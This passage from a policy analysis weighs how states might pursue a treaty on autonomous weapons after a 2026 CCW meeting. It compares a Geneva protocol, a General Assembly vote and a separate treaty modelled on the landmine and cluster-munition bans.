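The supporters may have enough votes, since 70 parties had backed negotiations on the Group's text by September. But the plan fails if six of them decline, and a party that backs negotiations by consensus may not be willing to force a conference on Russia and the United States. France offered in September to work on a mandate that everyone could accept, which suggests it was not preparing to outvote other countries.

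A majority cannot adopt a protocol either, since adoption still requires everyone's agreement. Supporters could get a formal conference and a draft text this way, but opponents could still reject the result on the last day. The attempt might be worthwhile anyway, because it would put opponents' objections to a finished protocol on the public record.

### A treaty through the General Assembly

In the General Assembly a majority can open negotiations, and no state has a veto. In March 2013, for example, Iran, North Korea and Syria used a conference's consensus rule to block the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international trade in conventional arms. Its supporters took the same text to the Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3.

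The parallel with autonomous weapons is imperfect. In 2013 the text was finished and the United States voted for it, whereas in 2026 there is only a list of elements, and the United States voted against even the request to negotiate. A closer precedent may be the treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states adopted in 2017 after the Assembly had called a conference. No nuclear-armed state took part in the conference or has joined the treaty.

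The October vote overstates support for taking the negotiations to the General Assembly. The 163 governments asked the CCW to negotiate, and some may have voted yes because the resolution kept the matter in Geneva. The seven states behind the one-year plan look like the natural core of an Assembly campaign, since the draft submitted to the UN General Assembly lists all of them but Panama among the 21 original sponsors of the 2025 resolution. They would have to find out how many of the 163 would follow them.

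Russia could hardly object on principle to moving a subject to the General Assembly and voting on it, because it had won the cybercrime mandate there in 2019 by 79 votes to 60, over the objections of the United States and the European Union.

### A separate treaty and the landmine record

States can also negotiate a treaty among themselves, with rules they choose. Two days before the Review Conference, Grete Herlofson, secretary-general of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and other countries to prepare such a "parallel process", modelled on the landmine and cluster munition treaties. After the conference, Løvold also concluded that states that want rules will have to pursue them elsewhere.

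Both earlier treaties grew out of disappointment with the CCW. Its 1996 mine rules fell short of a ban, so Canada invited willing governments to Ottawa that October, and its foreign minister challenged them to return with a treaty within fourteen months. In December 1997, 122 states signed one. In November 2006 the CCW's parties agreed only to more expert talks on cluster munitions. Norway announced its own process at the end of that conference, and in Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted a treaty banning the weapons. An unsatisfactory CCW mandate did not stop governments from negotiating elsewhere in either case, and the 2026 mandate need not stop them now.

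Singapore's objection that the most capable states would stay out applies to a binding treaty, and Japan raises it too. In May 2024 its government told the UN that the world needed effective rules more than legally binding ones, and that all states with advanced technology should help make the rules. 日本時事新聞 describes the worry that a treaty without China, North Korea, Russia and the United States would bind Japan while leaving its neighbours' weapons unrestricted.

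The landmine record partly supports the reply that a treaty can influence states outside it. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared, and the number of countries making them fell from about fifty to around a dozen. In 2014 the United States, although outside the treaty, limited its use of them to the Korean peninsula. But the Trump administration dropped that policy in 2020, and the Biden administration, which restored it in 2022, sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in November 2024. Russia has laid them there throughout the war.

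The withdrawals of Finland, Poland and the Baltic states from the Mine Ban Treaty in 2025 are more worrying for supporters of the landmine model, because a treaty has little effect where it is most needed if the members closest to the danger leave.

Mines go on killing farmers and children for decades after a war, usually in the country where they were laid, so giving them up benefited many governments even if their enemies kept them. Autonomous drones do most of their harm during the fighting, so a government that gave them up while its opponent kept them would get much less in return. Compliance would also be harder to check. Parties to the mine treaty had four years to destroy their stocks, and observers could count the mines, whereas an army could make a remotely piloted drone autonomous with a software update.

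This difference matters most as an argument against a total ban. Under a two-tier treaty, a state that obeyed limits on time and area while its enemy ignored them would be at less of a disadvantage, and some armies already follow similar limits to avoid hitting their own troops.

The landmine record also suggests that the choice between Geneva and a separate treaty is less stark than either side implies. China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States all stayed outside the 1997 ban but joined the CCW's amended mine protocol, which limits failure rates and sets rules for marking minefields. Willing states are therefore bound by a strict treaty, while a looser one also covers reluctant states. A coalition could begin work on a strict treaty for autonomous weapons while the expert group drafts a looser text for the 2028 meeting. However, the most committed governments might put their few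 diplomats into the separate talks and leave the CCW text to its critics. The seven states already face that choice, since the Group's next session begins on 1 March 2027.
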